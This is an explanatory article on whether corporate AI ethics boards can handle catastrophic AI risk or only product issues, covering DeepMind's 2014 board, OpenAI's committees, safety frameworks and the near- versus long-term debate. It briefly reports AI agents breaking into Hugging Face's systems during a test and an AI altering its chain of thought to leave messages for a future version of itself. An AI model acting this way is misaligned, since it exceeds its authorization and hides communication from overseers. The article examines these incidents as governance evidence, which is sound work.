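# Can corporate AI ethics boards work on long-term safety, or only on near-term product issues?

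## What an AI ethics board is, and how the dispute began

An AI ethics board is a standing body that an AI company sets up to judge its AI work on ethical or safety grounds. Since January 2014, people have argued over whether such boards can do anything about the risk that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, or only about ordinary matters such as privacy and skewed search results. That month Google bought DeepMind, a British company with the ambition to "solve intelligence", for a reported $400 million to $500 million, according to AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Efrati (2014) was the first to report, in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, that the deal came with an ethics board. Three days later, Bosker's *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction* (2014) explained the board by citing Shane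 Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, who in 2011 had called AI the "number 1 risk for this century". Bosker thought the promise of a board gave Legg's warning extra weight. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Dreams Are For Search, Not Robotics* (2014) instead argued that the board had better take privacy seriously, because DeepMind's researchers were going to work under Google's search expert, and did not mention extinction.

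The definition is deliberately broad. It excludes regulators and auditors hired for a single test, but includes bodies that companies have called councils, committees, panels and foundations. Whatever their names, their powers range from stopping a product from going on sale to only writing reports that nobody is required to read. The difference comes from who gives orders to whom in a company.

### Who holds power in a company

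In an ordinary company, the shareholders own the business and elect its board of directors, or governing board. The directors set the company's priorities, oversee its risks, and appoint the chief executive, whom they can also dismiss. The chief executive and other senior executives, together called the management, run the business from day to day. In an AI company, they decide which model to train, how to test it and when to sell it. Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in its best interest. Most work part-time and many sit on several boards, so they delegate detailed work to committees of directors (for audit, pay or risk) and rely on management for much of their information.

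An ethics board in this scheme has only the power that executives, directors or shareholders give it. An executive can promise to listen to it, the directors can delegate part of their authority to a committee, and the shareholders can write rights into the company's charter or agree to a special class of shares that carries them. How secure the power is depends on who granted it. A chief executive can dissolve a panel that he or she created, but not a committee of the directors, who could dismiss him or her.

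DeepMind's founders made their demand when they had the most bargaining power. Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor, said in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017) that to the best of his knowledge Google's offer was not the highest, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. Once Google owned DeepMind, a board for the company could have only the powers that the contract secured or that Google chose to allow.

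OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has become a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider interests beyond those of the shareholders, such as society's and the environment's. The directors still decide how to weigh those interests, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026). So the legal form allows them to put safety ahead of profit but does not by itself make them do so.

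### Four kinds of body under one name

An external advisory board consists of outsiders chosen by the company's executives. They report to those executives, who are free to ignore them. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council was one such board. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) describes the terms announced by Kent Walker, a Google executive. Members would review the company's projects and plans and write reports on whether any of them broke Google's own AI principles, but they would have no set agenda and no veto. Walker said the reports "will help keep us honest". Outsiders have no power over the company, but they can speak freely. Lin and Selinger, two philosophers who advise companies and governments themselves, thought outsiders were more willing to offend management because they need not worry about losing their jobs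 (*Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, 2014).

Internal review committees consist of employees whom management appoints and can remove. They answer to management, which can also close the committee. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, for example, recommends whether a project should go ahead and on what conditions. Committees like this see confidential plans and can give advice while a project is still taking shape. Lin and Selinger expected them to have more influence on a company's leaders than outsiders would. Executives may routinely follow the committees' advice, but they seldom have to. An ethics board is properly called an "advisory board" if the company is free to ignore its recommendations, so most staff committees are advisory boards too.

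A trust or nonprofit that appoints directors works from the other end of the company, through the rights that shareholders normally hold. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns about a quarter of the stock in OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. An ordinary holder of a quarter of the shares could lose every vote on who sits on the board. The Foundation also holds a special class of stock, however, and this gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the power to remove them, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's change of structure, set out in an update that September. Bodies of this sort usually choose their own new members. The Foundation answers to its charitable mission, and to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained 20 concessions before they let the present structure go ahead. Its hold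 on management is indirect, since it picks the people who pick the chief executive. (It is also a loose fit for the definition, because the nonprofit came first and created the business.)

Last, a governing board can form a committee from its own directors, who then answer to the full board. If the committee has formal powers over management, it is an oversight committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the clearest example, although it belongs to the Foundation's board rather than the company's (OpenAI Foundation, 2026, *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board*). Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can order OpenAI Group to reduce a risk or even halt the release of a model, and executives are legally required to comply.

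A company can have several of these bodies at once, as OpenAI does, so a claim that "the ethics board" approved or missed something is hard to assess without knowing which one the speaker means.

### Safety frameworks

When a board at a leading AI company reviews a model, it often works from a safety framework, a policy the developer publishes that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Safety frameworks apply to frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The company lists capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as breaking into computer networks or developing biological weapons, and sets a threshold for each. Staff then test new models against these thresholds. If a model crosses one, the company commits to putting certain safeguards in place before release or, in the most serious cases, to stopping development. Under its Preparedness Framework,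 for instance, OpenAI commits to halting further development of a model that reaches the "critical" level in biological and chemical research, cyber operations or AI research.

A board has a role where the policy calls for judgement, because test scores rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether a safeguard is good enough. At OpenAI, both questions go to a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group, which also works out how a given capability might lead to harm. The Safety and Security Committee oversees this process and can demand more safeguards or stop a release. That power comes from negotiations with the attorneys general, not from the framework. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that the framework did not mention the power and that OpenAI had last revised the text in April 2025, before those negotiations. A framework and a board's power can be separate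 at other companies too. A developer may publish a strict framework but let the executives who want to ship the model apply it, or it may appoint a board but give it no written standard for judging decisions.

How much a framework covers also affects what a board is likely to see. The Preparedness Framework applies to internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. The second policy mostly concerns models that OpenAI offers to outside users. It is also the one with legal force, since OpenAI faces penalties in California for breaking it. Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, calls it a watered-down version of the older policy. Its coverage is narrower, which matters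 to anyone who expects the worst accidents to happen before a release.

### Three questions that people run together

A near-term product issue is a harm from a product in use or close to release, such as bias, loss of privacy or unsafe advice. Long-term safety is work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, however soon that AI may arrive. The main concern is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Many people who fear such a catastrophe expect it to result from loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The term "long-term" can be misleading because it suggests a distant date. Christiano (2026), an AI safety researcher who was about to join the Safety and Security Committee, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss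 of control "in the very near term".

Commentators in 2014 disagreed about which of these DeepMind's board was for, but many of them were answering different questions. Some were discussing its mandate, meaning the questions a company assigns to a board. Efrati had reported that the board would devise rules for how Google could and could not use DeepMind's technology. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a well-known book on the dangers of superintelligent machines, told The Guardian three years after the deal that the board was "meant to focus on long-term issues". Both descriptions could be true, since rules for using a technology might cover next year's search engine as well as a machine more intelligent than its makers. Outsiders could not check, because DeepMind would not even disclose who the members were.

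Others predicted what the board would actually do. In *Google may be trying to take over the world* (2014), a thread on LessWrong, a forum whose users had long discussed the dangers of AI, one commenter suspected that the board existed for "more prosaic reasons", such as a rule against tilting medical search results towards drug companies that pay Google. After coming across statements by DeepMind's founders about the larger dangers, the commenter added that these worries might be the theoretical justification for the board, but that its real business would still be things like search results. This position was more careful than most at the time, because it allowed that the board's mandate and its daily work might differ.

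A third group had views about what a board ought to do. Patrick Lin, one of the two philosophers above, told the news site Re/code that an ethics board "should merely raise the potential issues" that software designers might overlook, as quoted in Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*. A machine-learning researcher, quoted by a user in *Google may be trying to take over the world*, thought the idea was premature and said the field was "a hell of a long way" from needing to worry about ethics. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk, welcomed the board as a step towards dealing with the risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the notice from FHI, he was also concerned about the smaller risks of rapid job loss and mass surveillance.

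These questions call for different evidence. The evidence for a board's mandate is in founding documents and company statements, though even these can leave a good deal open. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said that his committee was "not just talking about existential concerns" and that its work covered the whole range of safety and security problems of widely used AI systems. His description puts both sides of the 2014 dispute into one mandate. Yet OpenAI has not published how it interprets the words "safety and security", which limit the committee's right to approve or refuse the company's actions.

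To judge a board's conduct, one needs to know what its members discussed, what they asked for, and whether any decision changed as a result. A board can have a fine mandate on paper and still change nothing. Critics call it ethics washing when a company keeps a board to improve its reputation or fend off regulation. In 2014, Lin and Selinger wondered whether Google had agreed to the board as "window-dressing" to please DeepMind, though they welcomed the news whichever risks the board turned out to cover.

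What boards ought to do is partly a matter of values, but it also depends on the other two answers. Assigning extinction risk to a board would achieve little if the board could never change a decision about a dangerous model. A long record of boards dealing with search and privacy would not show that they can deal with nothing else, because their companies may never have asked them to. A single board that had stopped or altered a dangerous project would be better evidence that boards can do this work than any number of mandates.

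## Near-term product issues and long-term safety: where the line falls

Both sides of the argument over DeepMind's board assumed that skewed search results and human extinction are different kinds of problem, and that anyone can tell which kind a decision involves. The usual labels, "near-term" and "long-term", refer to timing, but people usually use them to mean several other things as well. These include how capable the system is, how severe and well documented the harm is, and whether the company is deciding how a product feature should work or how to train and test a model. Often all of these point to the same label, as with a familiar fault in today's search engine or a disaster that some future superintelligence might cause. When they don't, the labels are little help in deciding whether a case falls within a board's mandate.

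### What the labels combine

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, divided the distinction into four dimensions:

- *Capabilities*: whether the concern is about current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- *Impacts*: whether the effects on society are immediate or much further off.
- *Certainty*: whether people already understand the problem fairly well or have to speculate about it.
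- *Extremity*: whether to consider harms of every size or to give priority to the very large ones.

All four are matters of degree, and writers on AI often switch between them without noticing. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. A harm that today's systems cause slowly, and that nobody notices for thirty years, fits neither definition.

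Prunkl and Whittlestone worried about this sort of harm. They asked whether injustices from present algorithms might make inequality permanently worse, and whether apps that collect a lot of data are already changing people's expectations of privacy. Someone who associates the distant future only with superintelligence will miss such questions. Prunkl and Whittlestone also thought that dividing issues into only near-term and long-term had led researchers to neglect those in between, such as how current trends will affect particular industries in five to ten years.

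The labels can also hide what people disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on superhuman AI being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important it was to work on the problem now, and whether such work could achieve anything. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". He was asking how anyone could work productively on a problem so far from experience, though the comparison sounds like a point about dates.

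The most extreme possible harms tend to be the least certain, because nobody has seen most of them. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that this difference in certainty did much to divide the two camps. They added that some of the disagreement is moral. Someone who believes in helping the worst-off first will probably choose to work on fairness, whatever they think of the odds of a catastrophe.

Their four dimensions are meant for researchers choosing a topic. An ethics board judges a company's decisions, so for a board it also matters whether a decision concerns a product feature or the development of a model. A company can change a feature, such as a warning message or a ranking rule, in days, and change it back if the result is bad. Training a model affects every product the company later builds on it, and a dangerous model can do damage inside the company before any product exists, so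 a board that sees only finished products will review these decisions too late.

### Five cases

The table sorts five cases by when the harm comes, how capable the system is, how severe and certain the harm is, and what the company has to decide. The last case involves an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running programs and using websites.

| Case | When the harm comes | How capable the system is | How severe the harm is | How certain the harm is | What the company is deciding |
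|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased search results | Now | Modest | Small for most people, but spread over many | High: testers can measure the bias | A product feature |
| A board member's conflict of interest | At the next vote it affects | Irrelevant | Depends on what the vote is about | The interest is a fact, its effect on the vote a guess | Who may vote |
| A chatbot's advice to a user in crisis | Now | Modest to high | Up to the user's death | Likely among many users, hard to prove for one | A product feature, and perhaps the model's training |
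| A model that gives expert help with pathogens | As soon as the wrong person has access | Very high | Up to mass death | Uncertain: someone must try, and succeed | Development and release |
| An agent that acts outside its authorization during a test | During the test, before release | Very high | Usually limited, but catastrophic if people could not stop a stronger agent | The act is on record, but what it predicts is uncertain | Development and testing |

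Only biased search results fully fit the near-term label, and even that depends on how far ahead one looks, because a small bias that persists for decades could do lasting damage.

None of the five cases is long-term in every respect. The pathogen case comes closest, because the possible harm is vast and uncertain and requires a very capable model. But the danger starts as soon as someone with bad intentions can use the model, so it is also a harm from a product in use or close to release. Sorting by date would group it with the search results, while sorting by severity would group it with extinction.

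The agent case mixes near-term and long-term concerns in a different way. In July 2026, by OpenAI's own account, its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. This has already happened and is on record, so it is near-term in the plainest sense. But no customer was using a product, and the damage was far short of a catastrophe. It matters to people who fear loss of control mainly because of what a more capable agent might do in the same position.

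For the chatbot, most of the answers are near-term, even though a user may die, because the harm comes to one person at a time. Unlike with the pathogen, the company can learn from the first cases and correct the fault before it reaches everyone. It may still have to change the underlying model as well as the product. If training has made the model too eager to agree with people, adding a message with a helpline number will not fix that.

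A conflict of interest is a fault in the body making a decision, not in an AI system, so it is neither a near-term product issue nor a long-term safety issue. A director who owns shares in a supplier may sway a vote on buying office software or on whether a dangerous model is safe to release. An ethics board that handles only conflicts of interest could therefore still affect a company's most serious decisions, if its rules cover the people who make them.

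### Attempts to bring the two camps together

Researchers were already trying to reconcile the two camps before there were such cases to sort. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists". He thought their dispute was the wrong one to concentrate on, and wanted to redraw the factions according to people's reasons for developing AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, kept the two groups but said it was a mistake to see their issues as unconnected. They argued that policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could affect outcomes when AI is far more powerful, and that people working on today's problems could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

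In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrowed from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a course of action without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, a person worried about discrimination and a person worried about extinction could both support outside testing of AI models while disagreeing about which danger is worse. This is a practical proposal for a board with members from both camps, since they only need to vote the same way. It doesn't help when they want different things, such as when there is time to test a model for bias or for help with pathogens but not for both.

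Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, separates the fields by subject. AI safety, as he describes it, is mainly about existential risk, above all from an AI capable enough to compete with humanity for control. AI ethics tends to deal with problems of present technology, including bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use. He regards this as mostly a difference of emphasis. He keeps two groups and changes what defines them, whereas Prunkl and Whittlestone would have each researcher state a position on every dimension.

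How far apart AI safety and AI ethics are depends partly on what one counts. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, then looked at who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two. But 51% of the researchers with at least two papers had keywords from both fields in their work, so individuals seem less divided than their choice of co-authors suggests.

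Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed 95.4% of 3,555 AI ethics and safety papers as "disengaged", meaning that they neither dealt seriously with the other field's positions nor combined its concerns with their own. A language model scored the papers, and the two researchers checked 272 themselves. The figure is weaker evidence of a divide than it looks, because a technical paper on noisy data would count as disengaged even though it has no obvious reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other side, although ethics papers were about four times as likely to do so as safety papers. In 2022, while working on safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that the two communities "despise each other". If so, the hostility seldom appears in their papers, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh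 warn that a collection of papers may miss what people say on social media and in online forums.

### When work on one kind serves the other

Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, objected to the habit of treating the two efforts as rivals, and asked what resources, such as media attention, they were supposed to compete for. More practically for a company's ethics board, the same piece of work can sometimes reduce both near-term and long-term harms if they have the same cause.

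Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and AI safety research share a concern about tests that may not measure what their names suggest. A company has to rely on such tests to learn whether its model is biased or could help someone make a pathogen. On the ethics side, Eriksson and colleagues observed that many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) lack a clear definition of what they are meant to measure. On the safety side, Levinstein and Herrmann studied probes, tools that read a model's internal state to find out whether it represents a sentence as true. They found that a probe might be detecting something else, such as whether the sentence contains a negation. Among the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined its concerns with their own, about three quarters on each side raised the more general worry about whether evidence supports claims of safety.

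A board rule requiring staff to show what a test measures before anyone relies on its result would improve both bias tests and pathogen tests. The board would still need the company to run both, because a model can pass an excellent bias test and also explain how to make a virus more contagious.

Progress on a typical AI ethics concern, such as privacy, does not always help with a typical AI safety concern, such as robustness. Private learning limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Robust learning keeps a model's answers correct when an attacker makes small changes to its input. Ghazi and colleagues, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite, proved that learning which is both robust and private is "harder than robust or private learning alone". A company can still try for both, but someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and a board that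 covers only privacy would hear only the case for privacy.

A safeguard against one product issue can also worsen another. Methods for reducing toxic speech in language models have made the models' predictions more biased against marginalised groups. So when two problems share a cause, the board has reason to look for work that addresses both, but it has to check how each safeguard affects the other problem.

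### Why the date no longer separates them

When Google bought DeepMind, it was natural to call catastrophic risk "long-term", because most people who took it seriously thought it was decades away. According to Häggström, researchers still usually gave estimates in decades in 2020 and even 2021. The most ambitious forecast of that time, by Ajeya Cotra, put the median date for AI that transforms civilization at around 2050. Häggström wrote that by 2024 the estimates were often under ten years, and tended to be shorter nearer San Francisco. He proposed dropping the terms "near-term" and "long-term", since it is confusing to call something long-term when many leading experts think it may happen this decade.

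People at the companies have made similar forecasts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with broad, human-like abilities). Christiano's warning about loss of control is another example. These forecasts could well be wrong, and a company that needs investors has reason to sound confident. Even so, "long-term" is a poor label because it assumes the dangers are far off, which experts dispute. A board with a mandate for "long-term" issues might put off a danger that some of the company's own staff expect within a few years.

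Shorter forecasts have not persuaded everyone to change their priorities. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, says that it takes long-term risks seriously but concentrates on present and near-future harms. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), objects to the reasoning behind the opposite priority, in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by an almost endless number of future generations, outweighs any injustice that affects only people alive today. The paper argues that this probability is a personal judgement, which researchers collect by polling experts, and that the method leaves no room for rights that cannot be traded away for benefits elsewhere. It also argues that the method favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could weaken democracy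 until governments could no longer cooperate against any existential threat, and Loi and colleagues consider this route to collapse about as plausible as an AI with the wrong goals.

They accept that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other, but think this stops once one side treats existential risk as categorically more important than present harm.

Their objection to the arithmetic is strong against anyone whose case depends on future generations, but much weaker against someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years, because the victims would be people who are alive and have rights now. Their point about probabilities applies in both cases, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds. AlgorithmWatch's preference is also about what to do first, and one can hold it without believing that the more severe harms are far off.

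So it makes more sense to define long-term safety by severity, as work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, whenever it might occur. Extinction, permanent loss of control and mass death from an engineered pathogen are clearly catastrophic. The pathogen case is therefore a long-term safety issue even if the model is already on sale. So is the case of the agent that exceeded its authorization, because it is a warning sign of loss of control. Biased search results and bad advice to a user in crisis are near-term product issues, even if the advice seriously harms that user. A board member's conflict of interest falls in the same category as the issue they are voting on.

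## The case for keeping ethics boards to product issues

The case for leaving catastrophe out of an ethics board's work combines two claims. The first is that boards will end up dealing with near-term product issues, whatever their mandates, and the second is that they should. A person can hold either view without the other. For example, someone who fears human extinction from AI may expect a company's board to spend its meetings on privacy but wish it wouldn't.

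### What commentators expected in 2014

One commenter on LessWrong expected Google's AI ethics board to be "in any case" about privacy and "the more mundane safety issues" that arise when someone connects machine learning to a robot or a car. Those issues can include deadly ones, such as a faulty car. Robots were an obvious example because Google had bought seven robotics companies the month before. The comment appeared under *Google may be trying to take over the world*, a post that listed Google's recent purchases and asked whether anyone had "had a polite word with them about not killing all humans by sheer accident". People replying to the post argued over whether it was a bad sign that DeepMind had reportedly had to push for the board. The commenter gave no reasons for the prediction and did not say that the board should stay away from extinction.

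Patrick Lin's view, that a board should merely raise issues that software designers might not consider, sounds more like a recommendation. But Stanford CIS reproduces Re/code's paraphrase of Lin, so "merely" may be the reporter's word. Lin's view also limits what a board does with an issue, not which issues it takes up, and the designers of an AI tool could easily have overlooked extinction. In their own essay, Lin and Selinger thought a board might do more, such as suggest redirecting research to avoid a problem entirely, or recommend an open discussion before the public turned against the company.

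### Why a board might end up with products

Neither the commenter nor Lin set out an argument for the prediction. A reasonable version has five premises:

1. An ethics board acts on what the company brings to it.
2. Companies bring products.
3. Companies choose members for their knowledge of law, rights or medicine.
4. Harms from products give quick feedback, while a catastrophe gives none until it is too late.
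5. A company accepts a small correction more readily than a halt.

If all five are true, a board will probably come to deal mainly with near-term product issues, even if its mandate includes extinction.

DeepMind's early years support the idea that an ethics board depends on what the company brings to it. In a 2016 Technology Review profile, *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said its engineers did not yet need ethics advice when planning experiments. "We're nowhere near anything we would be worried about," he said. He may well have been right, but a board that hears only about the experiments that worry the company cannot tell when the company underestimates the risks of others. The best objection is that a board can have a right to demand information, or a safety framework can automatically refer a model to it once a test result crosses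 a threshold. So the premise holds for advisory boards without such rights. It still holds for other boards, though more weakly, because the company's staff run most of the tests and write up the results.

It was sensible to assume that companies would bring products to their ethics boards when Google was putting machine learning into image search in 2014. That assumption is still largely true, but it no longer supports limiting boards to near-term product issues. At a company like OpenAI, the model is the product, and a review before release can cover help with pathogens as well as biased answers. A board that reviewed only releases would still come too late for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved experimental models, according to TechRadar's *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem*.

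There is decent evidence about whom companies used to choose for ethics roles. Lin and Selinger noted that most chief ethics officers had been lawyers concerned with compliance. They preferred the hospital ethics committee, which a US presidential commission had recommended in 1983 and which includes doctors, nurses, bioethicists, theologians and philosophers as well as lawyers. Google had a similar mix in mind. According to Mizroch (2015), in *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, Suleyman said the company was building a team of academics, policy researchers, economists, philosophers and lawyers to work on ethics. People tend to notice the problems they have trained for, so a board of privacy lawyers will find privacy problems. But a company can also appoint people with other training. In 2026 Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, to which OpenAI's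 Safety and Security Committee belongs. A doctor would also be useful in judging a model that gives advice on pathogens. It is therefore not true of boards in general that their members are equipped only for product issues.

The point about feedback is harder to answer. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate and biased images in February 2024. Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline for further testing. A board could follow a case like this from complaint to remedy and handle the next one better. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligent AI.

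The objection is that warnings may come before a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in was one. Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI's 'Hugging Face' incident* reports that Suleyman described another on CNBC, in which OpenAI found evidence that an AI had altered its own chain of thought (the working notes a model writes on the way to an answer) to leave messages for a future version of itself. So boards now get some feedback about loss of control, and the premise holds only in a narrower form. Boards can learn from such incidents that a safeguard has failed, but several quiet months can't show them that it will hold against a more capable model. As TechRadar observes, no mathematical proof guarantees that a resourceful AI system will respect every restriction.

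Companies surely accept small corrections more readily than halts. Google could switch off one feature of Gemini and keep selling the rest, whereas a company that abandons a model loses everything it spent on training. But long-term safety work rarely starts with a demand to halt. A board can ask for another test, or for tighter limits on which computers an agent can reach. Companies also resist work on product issues. Lin and Selinger wrote that companies fear looking into anything beyond what the law requires, because doing so may compromise "plausible deniability" and invite lawsuits. The preference for small corrections therefore counts against work on catastrophic risk only where nothing short of a halt would reduce the danger.

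The argument works well as a forecast for a panel of outsiders with no right to information at a company that sells search and photo services. It is much weaker for a committee that reviews frontier models. Except for the difficulty of learning from catastrophes, each obstacle comes from an arrangement the company could change, such as who sits on the board or what staff must show it. The argument also predicts only how a board will spend its time, and a board could spend years on products without improving them.

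### Should boards leave catastrophe alone?

The argument for limiting ethics boards to product issues starts with the certainty of present harms. A board can identify the victims, ask them what happened, and check whether a remedy worked, none of which it can do for a future extinction. If existential risk also draws attention away from the people AI is harming now, a board that takes it up does them a disservice.

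Certainty alone does not settle how a board should use its time, because a company may fix some certain harms without being asked. Google had its reputation to protect when the Gemini images appeared. A board adds more where a harm is real but the company has little commercial reason to act, as when a fault affects a small group of users whose complaints attract no press. (Advocates of a wider mandate use the same reasoning, since no company would bear the full cost of a catastrophe.)

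Some people who worry about extinction have a reason to want boards to work on present harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing systems can make other existential risks worse. Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, that AI endangers humanity only in combination with ordinary human failings such as recklessness and shortsightedness. If so, a board could reduce the danger by correcting those failings in everyday product decisions, without studying AI takeover scenarios. They reply that people may need to study those scenarios to know which failings matter. A board could become very careful about bias and never ask whether an agent can switch off its own monitoring.

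### Suleyman's "real distraction"

In June 2015, Suleyman, then DeepMind's head of applied AI, made the best-known statement from inside a company that existential risk is a distraction. Speaking at a machine-learning event in London, he said it had "become a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and had "completely overshadowed the debate", Mizroch reported for the Wall Street Journal. He described AI as a tool whose capabilities people limit, like a washing machine or a tractor. Business Insider's *Google: The artificial intelligence we're working on won't destroy humanity* adds that he spent several minutes showing slides of impending natural disasters, which he thought more urgent.

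In context, the remark supports product-focused boards less than the quotation alone suggests. Suleyman was talking about public debate, and he refused to say what powers Google's ethics board had or who sat on it. He thought the hype mainly overshadowed the good that AI could do about food shortages, global warming and inequality. The article opens with the claim that Google's researchers consider anyone who talks about AI destroying humanity "preposterous", but Suleyman, quoted later, applies that word to discussing "consciousness and robot rights". He did take the secrecy around the board seriously, and said he had told Larry Page, Google's co-founder, that he objected to it.

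By 2023 Suleyman was running his own AI company, Inflection, and his position had become more complicated. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he called the obsession with superintelligence a "seismic distraction". He said that people in policy circles heard about machines taking over and decided the subject was not for them, but listened when he talked about misuse. He also warned that AI and biotechnology would soon help small groups cause harm on a scale never seen before, which is a long-term safety concern if concerns are classified by severity. He thought AI that pursues its own goals would become a legitimate worry in eight to twelve years.

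In November 2025 Suleyman, who had moved to Microsoft as head of its AI division, announced that the company would pursue a "humanist superintelligence" designed to stay controllable (*MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, 2025). After the Hugging Face incident he wrote that more capable AI could pose a "catastrophic threat to human civilization", as quoted in CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*. He told Herrera (2026), in *‘Now's the time’ for top labs to coordinate on safety*, that coordination would mean disclosing to third parties how capable each company's models were. By the end of November he was calling safety and alignment "the only thing that matters", and on 1 December The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quoted him as saying "if we can't align it we should not build it".

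His change of mind shows the risk of writing such a judgement into a board's mandate. A company that had excluded loss of control in 2015, on the advice of one of its best-informed executives, would have needed to rewrite the mandate by 2026. The change does not prove that he was wrong in 2015, since a danger can be too remote to deserve much attention one year and urgent a decade later, and he has commercial interests now as he did then.

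### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

Many others have made the same claim about distraction, often more forcefully. A 2023 Nature editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A UK House of Lords committee was milder. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it considered apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, but said nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

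Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from such sources. It holds that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. They found little support for any of these steps. The popularity of ChatGPT explains both the concern about existential risk and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated debates, usually by playing risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on present problems such as deepfakes.

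These examples date from 2023 and 2024, and selected cases are limited evidence. One of the paper's researchers also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Still, the paper concedes, fairly, that some distraction is possible, even if a large amount is unproven. For instance, someone worried about bias might put money into cleaning up a model's training data, which someone worried about an AI takeover might think useless.

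The most direct test comes from three online survey experiments in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the study, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with the control group.

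| What participants rated | First measured | June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (P under 0.01), February | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P under 0.01), February | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (P = 0.051), May | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (P = 0.37), May | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |

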